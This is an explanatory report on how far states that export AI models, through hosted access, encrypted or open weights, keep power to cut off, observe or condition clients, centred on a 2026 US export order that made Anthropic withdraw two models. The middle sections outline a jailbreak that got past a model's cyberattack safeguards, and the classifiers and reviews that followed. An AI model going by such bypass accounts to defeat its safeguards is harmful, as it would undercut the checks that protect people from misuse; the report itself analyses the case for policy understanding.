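# Exported AI services and models: whether the exporting state keeps control after transfer

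## What is exported, and what keeping control would mean

Exported artificial intelligence is AI that a company in one country supplies to a customer in another. The customer may rent it over the internet, install it on its own machines, or download it for free. The supplier's home state has legal power over the supplier, and through the supplier it may keep some power over the system long after the transfer. How much power it keeps depends largely on what the customer has received.

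Every such sale has three parties. The provider is the company that supplies the model, service or computing power. The exporting state is the one with jurisdiction over the provider. The client is the foreign government, company or person that receives what the provider supplies. In practice the exporting state is usually the United States or China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that these two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced models, and that all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from them.

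### Models, weights and computing power

An AI model is a computer program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input and returns a result, such as text or code. Engineers first design the architecture, which is the arrangement of those operations. Before training, the program's results are meaningless. To train it, engineers run large quantities of data through the program while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its numerical settings, called model weights, to improve the results.

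This account follows the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect, but the bureau's reason for singling out the weights still holds. Outsiders can often look up a model's architecture or work it out, whereas producing a new set of weights for an advanced model takes a large cluster of advanced chips. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can also run a copy of the model, as the law professor Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

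Running a trained model on new input, called inference, also requires chips, though far fewer than training does. US export law rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, which is enough to put it in the main US control category for AI chips. A chip that scores only 1,600 can also fall into that category if it packs enough performance into a small area.

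Besides weights and chips, a client needs data systems, security software, applications and people who can run them. A full-stack export bundles most of this into one sale. The law firm Steptoe lists chips, servers, models, data pipelines and cloud services among the contents of packages promoted by the US government's American AI Exports Program. An exporter can lose control of one layer and keep control of another, so it matters which layer the client holds.

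### Five forms of delivery

Providers deliver models in five main forms, which the table lists in order of how much the client holds.

| Form of delivery | Where the weights are | Who administers the machines | Can the client read and copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Provider's country | Provider | No |
| Provider-run local instance | Client's country | Provider | No |
| Encrypted weights | Client's machines | Client, within limits the provider sets | No, unless the protection fails |
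| Readable weights | Client's machines | Client | Yes |
| Open-weight release | Anywhere | Whoever downloads them | Yes, like everyone else |

Under hosted access, the client sends requests over a network, usually through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program call on another. The provider's servers run the model and return only its outputs. An engineer can still use those outputs to train another model to copy the first one's abilities, a technique called distillation. A group of technology companies described this in an open letter as a way to "help train or improve another" model, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Some of a model's abilities can therefore be transferred abroad even if its weights stay in the exporting state.

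A provider-run local instance puts the weights in a data centre in the client's country, so the client's data can stay in the country and local courts have jurisdiction over the building. Custody, meaning physical and administrative possession, may be split between a local company that owns the building and the provider's engineers, who hold the administrator credentials and install the software. Clients who dislike this arrangement can ask for confidential computing, which runs data and code inside protected hardware designed to keep the machine's operator from reading them. By April 2026 at least two US cloud companies offered it in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Confidential computing limits what the provider can see but does not stop the provider from shutting the service down.

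The same hardware can protect the provider from the client. The provider sends the model's weights in encrypted form, which makes them useless without a key. To get the key, the client's machine first produces a remote attestation, a signed report that proves to the provider which hardware and software are running. If the report is satisfactory, the provider releases the key into the protected part of the chip, and the model runs there. The client owns the machine and can unplug it, but cannot inspect the model. The provider may be able to withhold the next key.

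A client that can read the model's weights no longer has that last dependence on the provider. It can copy the weights, run them on a network with no outside connection, and change the model's behaviour through further training (fine-tuning). The provider still has its contract and whatever the exporting state's law adds to it. Fear of the consequences may make the client comply, but neither the contract nor the law can physically stop the model from running.

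An open-weight release makes a model available to everyone at once. According to an article in Lawfare, when the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it advertised that any enterprise could download the model and run it on its own hardware. The provider may never learn who its clients are. Clients also benefit from thousands of other users who can find faults in the same model and publish fixes, which would not happen with a private transfer of weights. But the developer still decides whether to train a successor, and *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building search systems from fully open models, warns that open weights leave dependencies further upstream unresolved.

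Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish between depending on a foreign-operated service and possessing an artefact that a state can run under its own control. Hosted access and the provider-run instance are services, while readable and open weights are artefacts. Encrypted weights look like an artefact but can behave like a service, so they are the hardest form to judge from marketing material.

### Five powers an exporter might keep

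"Control" covers several different abilities, and an exporter can have one without the others.

- The power to cut off: ending the client's use of the system from outside. The press often calls this a "kill switch".
- The power to observe: learning what the client asks of the system, or at least how much it uses it and when.
- The power to set conditions: making continued use depend on how the client behaves, inside the system or elsewhere.
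- The power to change behaviour: altering what the system does while the client goes on using it.
- The power to withhold improvements: leaving the delivered system alone and refusing newer versions, repairs or chips.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how states exploit networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. It calls the ability to cut others off the chokepoint effect and the ability to observe the traffic the panopticon effect. In international bank messaging, the United States and its allies together had both. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies at the hubs to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand the exclusion of other states. In AI, too, either ability can exist without the other. For example, a provider that uses confidential computing may be unable to read a client's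 requests but still able to refuse them.

An exporting state can also set conditions on matters beyond the exported system. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of a deal for American chips and partnership. The power to set conditions usually depends on some other power, because the importing state can ignore a condition if breaking it has no consequences.

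Changes in a model's behaviour are harder for a client to detect than a cut-off. A provider that runs the model can retrain it or tighten its filters, and the client may notice only that some answers have become less useful. A provider can also train a behaviour into the weights before delivering them. Clients who receive the weights can avoid later changes by refusing updates, but then they forgo improvements. *Sovereign AI* (2025) raises the possibility that even a model that begins under national control could acquire foreign dependencies through its updates and its links to outside services.

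Withholding improvements affects a client slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a client could therefore train a model equal to its frozen one with an eighth of the original computing power. But the cost of the leading models' final training runs has grown about three and a half times a year since 2020, so the client would still fall further behind those models. Whether that hurts the client depends on the task. Sorting documents does not require the newest model, but defending a network against attackers who have it may.

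### Control, influence and whose power it is

In this report, an exporter controls a system if it can bring about a particular result in that system over the client's objection. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines control similarly from the owner's side, as the practical ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate them and act. Influence is weaker because it makes some options cheaper or more familiar but leaves the choice to the client.

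CNAS, a Washington think tank, observes that open-weight models spread the provider's technical standards and surrounding products while weakening its direct control. Another Lawfare article compares China's open models with the subsidised telephone equipment that Chinese companies once sold abroad. In both cases, the client adopts a cheap component and then comes to depend on everything that connects to it. That dependence could turn into control if the same supplier also ran the data centre, but the published weights alone give the supplier no means of compelling anyone.

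The provider's power also differs from the state's. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) distinguishes them by the tools each uses. Governments restrict exports, screen investments and impose sanctions, while companies decide who gets scarce capacity, write licence terms, design technical interfaces and choose which customers to support.

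A company can use its means of control without a government order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith (2025), based the decision on the company's standard terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He presented it as a decision about what a company offers its customers, adding that Microsoft "is not a government or a country".

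The episode also shows that a provider can learn how a customer uses its services without reading the customer's content. According to Smith, Microsoft did not access the ministry's content but reviewed Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements and internal messages. It found evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of a report in *The Guardian*. The newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. This limit was partly Microsoft's own choice, and another provider, or Microsoft under a court order, might have a different one.

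### The argument for lasting control

The case for thinking that exported AI stays under the exporter's control rests on three premises:

1. **Hold.** The provider keeps a technical or contractual hold on the system.
2. **Direction.** The exporting state can direct the provider to use that hold.
3. **No timely replacement.** The client cannot replace the system before the loss does serious harm.

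The exporting state keeps control only if all three conditions are met. If the provider has no hold, it cannot carry out the state's orders. If the state cannot direct the provider, the power belongs to a company, which may use it against the state's wishes or refuse to use it. If the client can switch to an alternative in time, it is inconvenienced but can carry on as before.

Direction depends mostly on law. Farrell and Newman argue that a state needs jurisdiction over the companies at the hub and domestic institutions that can oblige them to act. In the United States, an export licence is the government permission a company needs before it sends or releases a controlled item to a foreign party. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover all items in the United States and US-origin items "wherever located", but exclude most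 published information and software. The Research Foundation for SUNY's *Export Control Definitions*, written for university staff, defines a re-export as sending an item from one foreign country to another. Re-exports may need permission too. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* guidance, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Rozenshtein explains that the Commerce Department can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without the usual public rulemaking.

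Market share is a poor measure of how long a client would need to replace an exported model. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists switching costs, the time needed to test and approve a substitute, existing stocks, and the time needed to build new capacity as factors. Suppose a client can manage for two weeks without its model and needs thirteen weeks to bring another into service. The exporter then has about eleven weeks in which a cut-off would do serious harm. If the client already has a tested substitute running, there is no such period. But even a client that replaces its system in a week cannot take back what the exporter learned through observation in the year before.

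The argument is about what an exporter can do. A state might still choose not to cut off its allies, because doing so would also hurt its own companies' sales and make future buyers wary.

### What each side fears

Exporters worry about losing control of a dangerous technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in its 2025 rule that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction or mount powerful cyberattacks. It saw some risk of theft even when the recipient was trustworthy and its government was an ally with good export controls. Missing model weights are harder to contain than a missing chip because people can copy them to any number of countries within an hour, and nobody can recall the copies.

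Beijing has the same worry. According to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), China has gained influence abroad by giving models away, yet Reuters reported in July 2026 that its government was considering export controls on them. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) see a policy taking shape under which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use.

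Clients fear that the exporter will succeed in keeping control. Many governments now call for AI sovereignty, a state's ability to obtain, run and govern AI on its own terms, and their calls grew louder after a US order in June 2026 led the American company Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* records a complaint by Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, that a foreign government had switched off the model while British researchers were studying it and British companies were testing it.

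The US State Department told its diplomats to answer such complaints by saying "There is no government 'magic button'", according to *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. This is a fair description of the technology, since no official in Washington has a switch. But a government can produce the same result if it can write to a company that has one, and the client has little reason to care who used it.

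The likelihood of a deliberate cut-off is disputed. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the fears are overblown. He regards the June order as a hasty response to a reported security flaw, and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce allies has less damaging ways to do it than ordering its most profitable companies to shut off their services. But he also reports that the European Union's most senior digital official asked for guarantees of access in Washington and did not get any.

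Guarantees might not have settled the matter anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars between them on their own satellite systems. Europe is the most telling example because most of the countries that paid for its system, Galileo, were American allies and none of them had been cut off.

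### One ministry, five purchases

The three premises are easier to test with a hypothetical case, in which a defence ministry obtains the same model in all five forms of delivery. It uses the model to summarise intelligence reports, plan the movement of supplies and look for weaknesses in its software. Where the form of delivery allows, the ministry runs the model on its own machines, using chips from companies in the exporting state. The two states are allies when the work begins. Allies have tolerated such arrangements before, and an article in Lawfare suggests that Canada, for example, may once have been content with some American control over AI-equipped weapons. After a year the two governments quarrel, and the exporting state wants to use the model as leverage.

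After a day, the exporting state's only significant powers are those that take effect at once: refusing requests, cancelling credentials and perhaps withholding a key. The importing ministry must rely on whatever substitute it prepared beforehand, because it has had no time to prepare another.

After a month, permissions may have expired, the provider's engineers may have gone home, and a fault they would have fixed in an afternoon may still be there. The ministry has also had time to install a different model, if it has chips to run one on.

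After a year, the exporting state may be able to do more harm by refusing to sell newer models and replacement chips than by switching off a service, though the reverse was true at first. By then the ministry has either replaced a service that was cut off on the first day or learned to work without it. A model that kept running is a generation or more out of date, and some of the chips it runs on have failed.

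The ministry can also withhold operational data. Military AI depends on good data of this kind, and the French defence company Thales (2026) acknowledges that armed forces, not their suppliers, control the largest pools of it. A provider that abandons the ministry loses a customer and access to data that it may not be able to buy elsewhere.

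## Cutting off a model that runs on the provider's servers

A provider only has to stop answering requests to end access to a model it hosts. The clearest test so far of the second premise, that the exporting state can direct the provider, is the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### How a provider refuses service

A program that uses a hosted model sends an API key, a long secret string that identifies the customer's account, with every request. The provider's server checks that the key is valid and that the account is in good standing and has permission to use the model. Many providers also look up the country of the sender's network address. The text reaches the model only after these checks. Chat websites run much the same checks, with a password instead of a key. Each check relies on a record that the provider's staff can edit, and an edit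 takes effect at the next request or soon after.

The provider can therefore choose how widely to cut.

| What the provider does | Who loses access | How a client might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Revokes a key | Programs that use the key | Create another key in the same account |
| Removes one model from an account's permissions | One customer, for that model | Use a different model |
| Suspends an account | One customer and all its staff | Open another account or buy through an intermediary |
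| Blocks a region | Everyone who appears to connect from there | Route traffic through a server in another country |
| Withdraws the model | Everyone | No way round while the weights stay on the provider's servers |

Region blocks are inexpensive but imprecise, because a network address shows roughly where a connection comes from and nothing about the person using it. A block on Canada, for example, lets through a Canadian working in Chicago and may stop an American visiting Toronto.

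Many clients buy access to a model from a cloud company that resells it, not directly from the developer. The cloud company checks their credentials and bills them, so the developer may need its help to cut one of them off. The exporting state can send an order to the reseller as well as the developer, but the arrangement also slows any return to service. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set a date for reopening the model on its own services but promised only to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

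A provider can also refuse individual requests because of what they contain. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. When they block a client's request to Fable 5, the older and weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the client keeps its account.

### What the provider can see

Unless the provider uses confidential computing, a client's text passes in readable form through machines that the provider administers. The provider also has the account name, payment details, network addresses, and the time and size of every request. How long it keeps the text depends on its policy and contracts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate misuse, and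 concedes that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes closer inspection, in which classifiers check the model's output as it is generated. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and flagged activity can lead to a review of other conversations in the same account. OpenAI designed these checks to catch attackers, but a government could also use them to learn what a foreign client was working on, if it had the means to demand the results. OpenAI is working with business customers on detection methods that preserve more privacy and on safety controls that customers would operate themselves.

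Even with all this information, a provider may not know a user's citizenship, because ordinary commercial accounts do not require a passport. This lack of citizenship data determined how many people lost access in June 2026.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, meant for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its models to find and fix weaknesses in software.

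Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models.

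The next day, a Friday, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. He said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. Lawyers disputed whether export law covered this kind of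 access, but Anthropic complied before arguing its case.

Anthropic could not cut off only the foreign nationals covered by the order, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking access by region would have breached the order by leaving foreign nationals inside the United States with access. Anthropic therefore withdrew the two models from everyone and left its other models running.

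The government moved quickly partly because few people had to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve a letter of this kind.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

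The administration considered the jailbreak serious and Anthropic obstructive. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or pull the model. Similarly, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios, in *They screwed us* (2026), that Anthropic initially took the position that "this is not a real issue". IAPP summarises a Politico account in which officials described the export controls as a last resort after "begging them for hours".

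Anthropic's account of the facts differs. In its June 12 statement, the company wrote that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the technique to consist of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the matter. Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5 for release.

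Over the following two weeks, Anthropic gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. For one vulnerability, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit it. All eight other models that Anthropic names could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

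These results show that this jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, but the government's concern was broader. A later jailbreak could do more harm, because Fable 5 contains the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. An official could accept every test result and still take the bypass as a sign that the barrier between the two products was weak.

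Anthropic replied by distinguishing narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a single behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. Government testers, private firms and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, and the company argued that no developer could release any model if one of these were enough to force a recall.

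The government has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. Kessler denied that the order "was based on a phone call" and said that officials had evaluated the risk themselves. When asked which officials, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is correct, that judgement is hard to reconcile with an emergency order based on the weakness of the original safeguards.

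### The terms of return

Access came back in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter, and to their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when he lifted the restrictions on both models. Customers around the world could use Fable 5 again on July 1. Anthropic and the government were still discussing wider access to Mythos 5, including for Glasswing's foreign members.

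Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the technique in Amazon's report, which it does in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure does not measure resistance to jailbreaks in general. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, as Anthropic acknowledged. Customers outside the United States therefore received a slightly more restrictive model because of a negotiation in Washington in which they had no part.

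Anthropic also agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and inform it of any malicious activity, according to Lutnick's letter as reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company's own list of commitments is more specific. For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards. It will also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

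Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity may matter to a foreign client for longer than the 18 days of controls. It gives the exporting state a regular source of information about misuse of the service, and Anthropic and the government will decide what counts as malicious. The published terms don't require Anthropic to hand over a friendly ministry's ordinary questions, but a ministry that tests its own networks for weaknesses will sometimes look much like an attacker to Anthropic.

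### Requests backed by a threat

OpenAI received no such order but still limited its next release. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that 20 partners would get access and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the government was approving them one at a time.

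OpenAI announced the limited preview on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. It said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The public release followed on July 9, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The two-week delay withheld an improvement from clients without cutting off any system they already used. This method is attractive to a state because clients don't have to rebuild business processes when a model they don't yet rely on is withheld.

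OpenAI was formally free to refuse. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. But two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, its main rival had lost its two best products in one evening. Kessler later linked that loss to the scheme, telling the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

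Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was blunter in an October 2026 video interview, summarised in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). Michael is also a vice chair of a White House task force on AI, responsible for the government's relations with AI companies. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep those companies in line, he said yes. He cited earlier limits on encryption exports and mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another tool. He said Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model.

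A request may not be enough to get a model withdrawn, as that refusal shows. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted calls to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The government succeeded only after it turned the request into a legal order backed by penalties. Michael's remarks also point to a risk that has little to do with how a client behaves. If the government uses export controls to discipline American companies, foreign clients can lose their service because of a dispute between the provider and its own government.

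### Whether the state can choose its target

Before the June 12 order, the government had removed one foreign client from Anthropic's service without disturbing anyone else, which suggests that a state can cut off particular clients. The order itself seems to be poor evidence of this, because it affected Americans as much as foreigners.

The client was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which follows a Wired report, it was among roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June. US officials suspected it of ties to China, and the company said the suspicion was baseless. Herrera and Nolan, citing a source close to Anthropic, report that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company and that Anthropic quickly did so. The White House says it threatened export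 controls over the matter, while Anthropic's side says the company acted without any such threat. In either case, a request about one named client was enough to have it cut off, with no published order and apparently no hearing.

Lutnick's list of June 26 and the approvals for GPT-5.6 both replaced a nationality test that the companies could not apply with a list of organisations that they could. Lutnick even let the listed organisations' foreign employees use Mythos 5.

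Two earlier cases involving Microsoft, neither about AI, show the same method under sanctions law. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Many Europeans took this to mean that an American company had cut off the court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied this, saying the company had not stopped providing services to the court. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection of "its sanctioned official". Both accounts can be true if Khan's mailbox was closed while the rest of the court's service continued. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court took the final step in disconnecting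 him.

The other case involved Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49 per cent owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on July 18, 2025. A few days later its staff lost access to Microsoft's email and messaging services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, complaining that Microsoft had cut it off from its own data and from products it had paid for, although neither American nor Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services by July 30.

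The pressure on Nayara came from the European Union, while the provider was American and the client was in India. A large provider has staff, property and customers in many countries, any of which may be able to influence it. This weakens the exporting state's exclusive control over the provider, but it doesn't make the client safer, since the client now has several governments to worry about.

In all these cases the cut was narrow when the authorities could name the person or organisation, and broad when they named a category that the provider did not record. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Anthropic described blocking only foreign persons as infeasible "on short notice". With more time a provider could demand identity documents, and a later order of the same kind might then leave Americans' access intact. Despite Anthropic's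 difficulty in June, a foreign defence ministry is about as easy to single out as SK Telecom was, because it has a contract, a billing address and probably its own account. It could try to buy through a reseller or a front company, but it would risk losing access again whenever the provider found out.

### How long a cut-off can last

Cutting off a model harms the client only while the client has no substitute. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the June order was hard to sustain because it left GPT-5.5 on sale. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic had given to selected companies in April, had completed the same attack more often.

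The commentary is more persuasive about the jailbreak than about the models. In June, a client that wanted to find routine bugs could switch to GPT-5.5 or to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic was still selling, but one that needed the full abilities of Mythos 5 could not buy them elsewhere. The nearest rival was probably GPT-5.6, which OpenAI found competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. The government had that model restricted too when it appeared. Because only a few American companies were at the frontier, Washington could block the best substitutes by approaching each company in turn. A sanctions listing does this in one step because it binds every American company.

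It had no such power over Chinese developers. Kimi K2.7 had matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, and by the end of June Chinese companies were publishing open-weight models that rivalled Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. These models were good enough for most office work and much programming, but could not yet replace Mythos 5.

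Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic had added a safeguard and accepted conditions, so he may have stopped because he had what he wanted. Nothing in the published parts of his letters suggests that rival models changed his mind. But he was also under pressure at home. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from large firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, had asked him to withdraw the order, and Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn it. Much of this opposition arose because the order had taken a defensive tool away from Americans. A cut-off aimed at one foreign ministry would inconvenience few American voters or companies, so the government could probably keep it up for much longer.

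The June case is a weak guide to the damage from such a cut-off, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable and hardly any organisation can have come to depend on it. The ministry in the earlier example, with a year of supply planning built around one hosted model, would be much worse off from the first day. A substitute would protect it best if it came from a company that the exporting state could not order to stop service.

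## How export law treats model weights and remote access

In June 2026, the US government used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, although customers had used them only as a service and had never received the weights. Lawyers still disagree about whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The answer depends on whether the government meant to control the weights, remote use of the models, the models' answers, or access by foreign staff inside the company, because US law treats each of these differently. China proposed rules in October 2026 that define what is controlled in a different way.

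### The weights

Every item on the US control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security created one for model weights, 4E091, in the framework usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The bureau's official abstract described the new control as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (dual-use means useful for both civilian and military purposes). The entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not to open-weight models.

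The entry never had any practical effect. Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025. Two days before that, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it, effective November 19, 2026. In that document, the bureau wrote that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed. Some commentators give an earlier date. Rozenshtein, for example, writes that President Trump rescinded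 the rule immediately on retaking office, but that was four months before the announcement and nearly two years before the repeal.

On June 12, 2026, the regulations still included a control on model weights, but the Commerce Department did not rely on it. Rozenshtein points out that it would have been of little use, because a control on weights does not apply to the ordinary users of a hosted model.

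Some export controls on weights remain after the repeal. Most items without their own entry on the US control list fall into a residual class called EAR99, which usually requires no licence. A company still may not send these items to embargoed countries or blacklisted parties, or for forbidden uses such as weapons of mass destruction. An American provider can therefore probably deliver a model's weights to an allied defence ministry without seeking permission, unless the model was built for military use and falls under the separate rules on arms. The bureau can also require a licence for a particular delivery by sending an "is informed" letter.

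When a sale needs no licence, an exporting state that wants lasting control loses the routine chance a licence application gives its officials to ask where the machines will be, who will guard them and whether the client promises not to pass the weights on. Officials then have to notice the sale themselves and intervene before the client has its copy.

### Remote use of the model

The bureau issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, on software that customers used over the internet, an arrangement similar to hosted access. According to Mayer Brown, the bureau consistently held that remote access to such software is not an export as long as no technology or source code passes to the user. The opinions are still on the bureau's website, and the cloud industry has relied on them for years.

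The bureau can change its own opinions, but a statute would give it stronger legal authority. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorizes the regulations, to let the bureau regulate remote access to items the regulations cover. The bill was still pending in Congress on June 30, 2026.

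If the bill passed, the bureau would still have to write a rule naming the items and users before any client needed a licence. It could quite easily write one for renting advanced chips, which are already on the control list. The weights of leading models no longer have an entry on the list, so a rule on using those models remotely would probably need a new entry.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the House thought existing law did not cover remote use. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and a 2026 vote in one chamber is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

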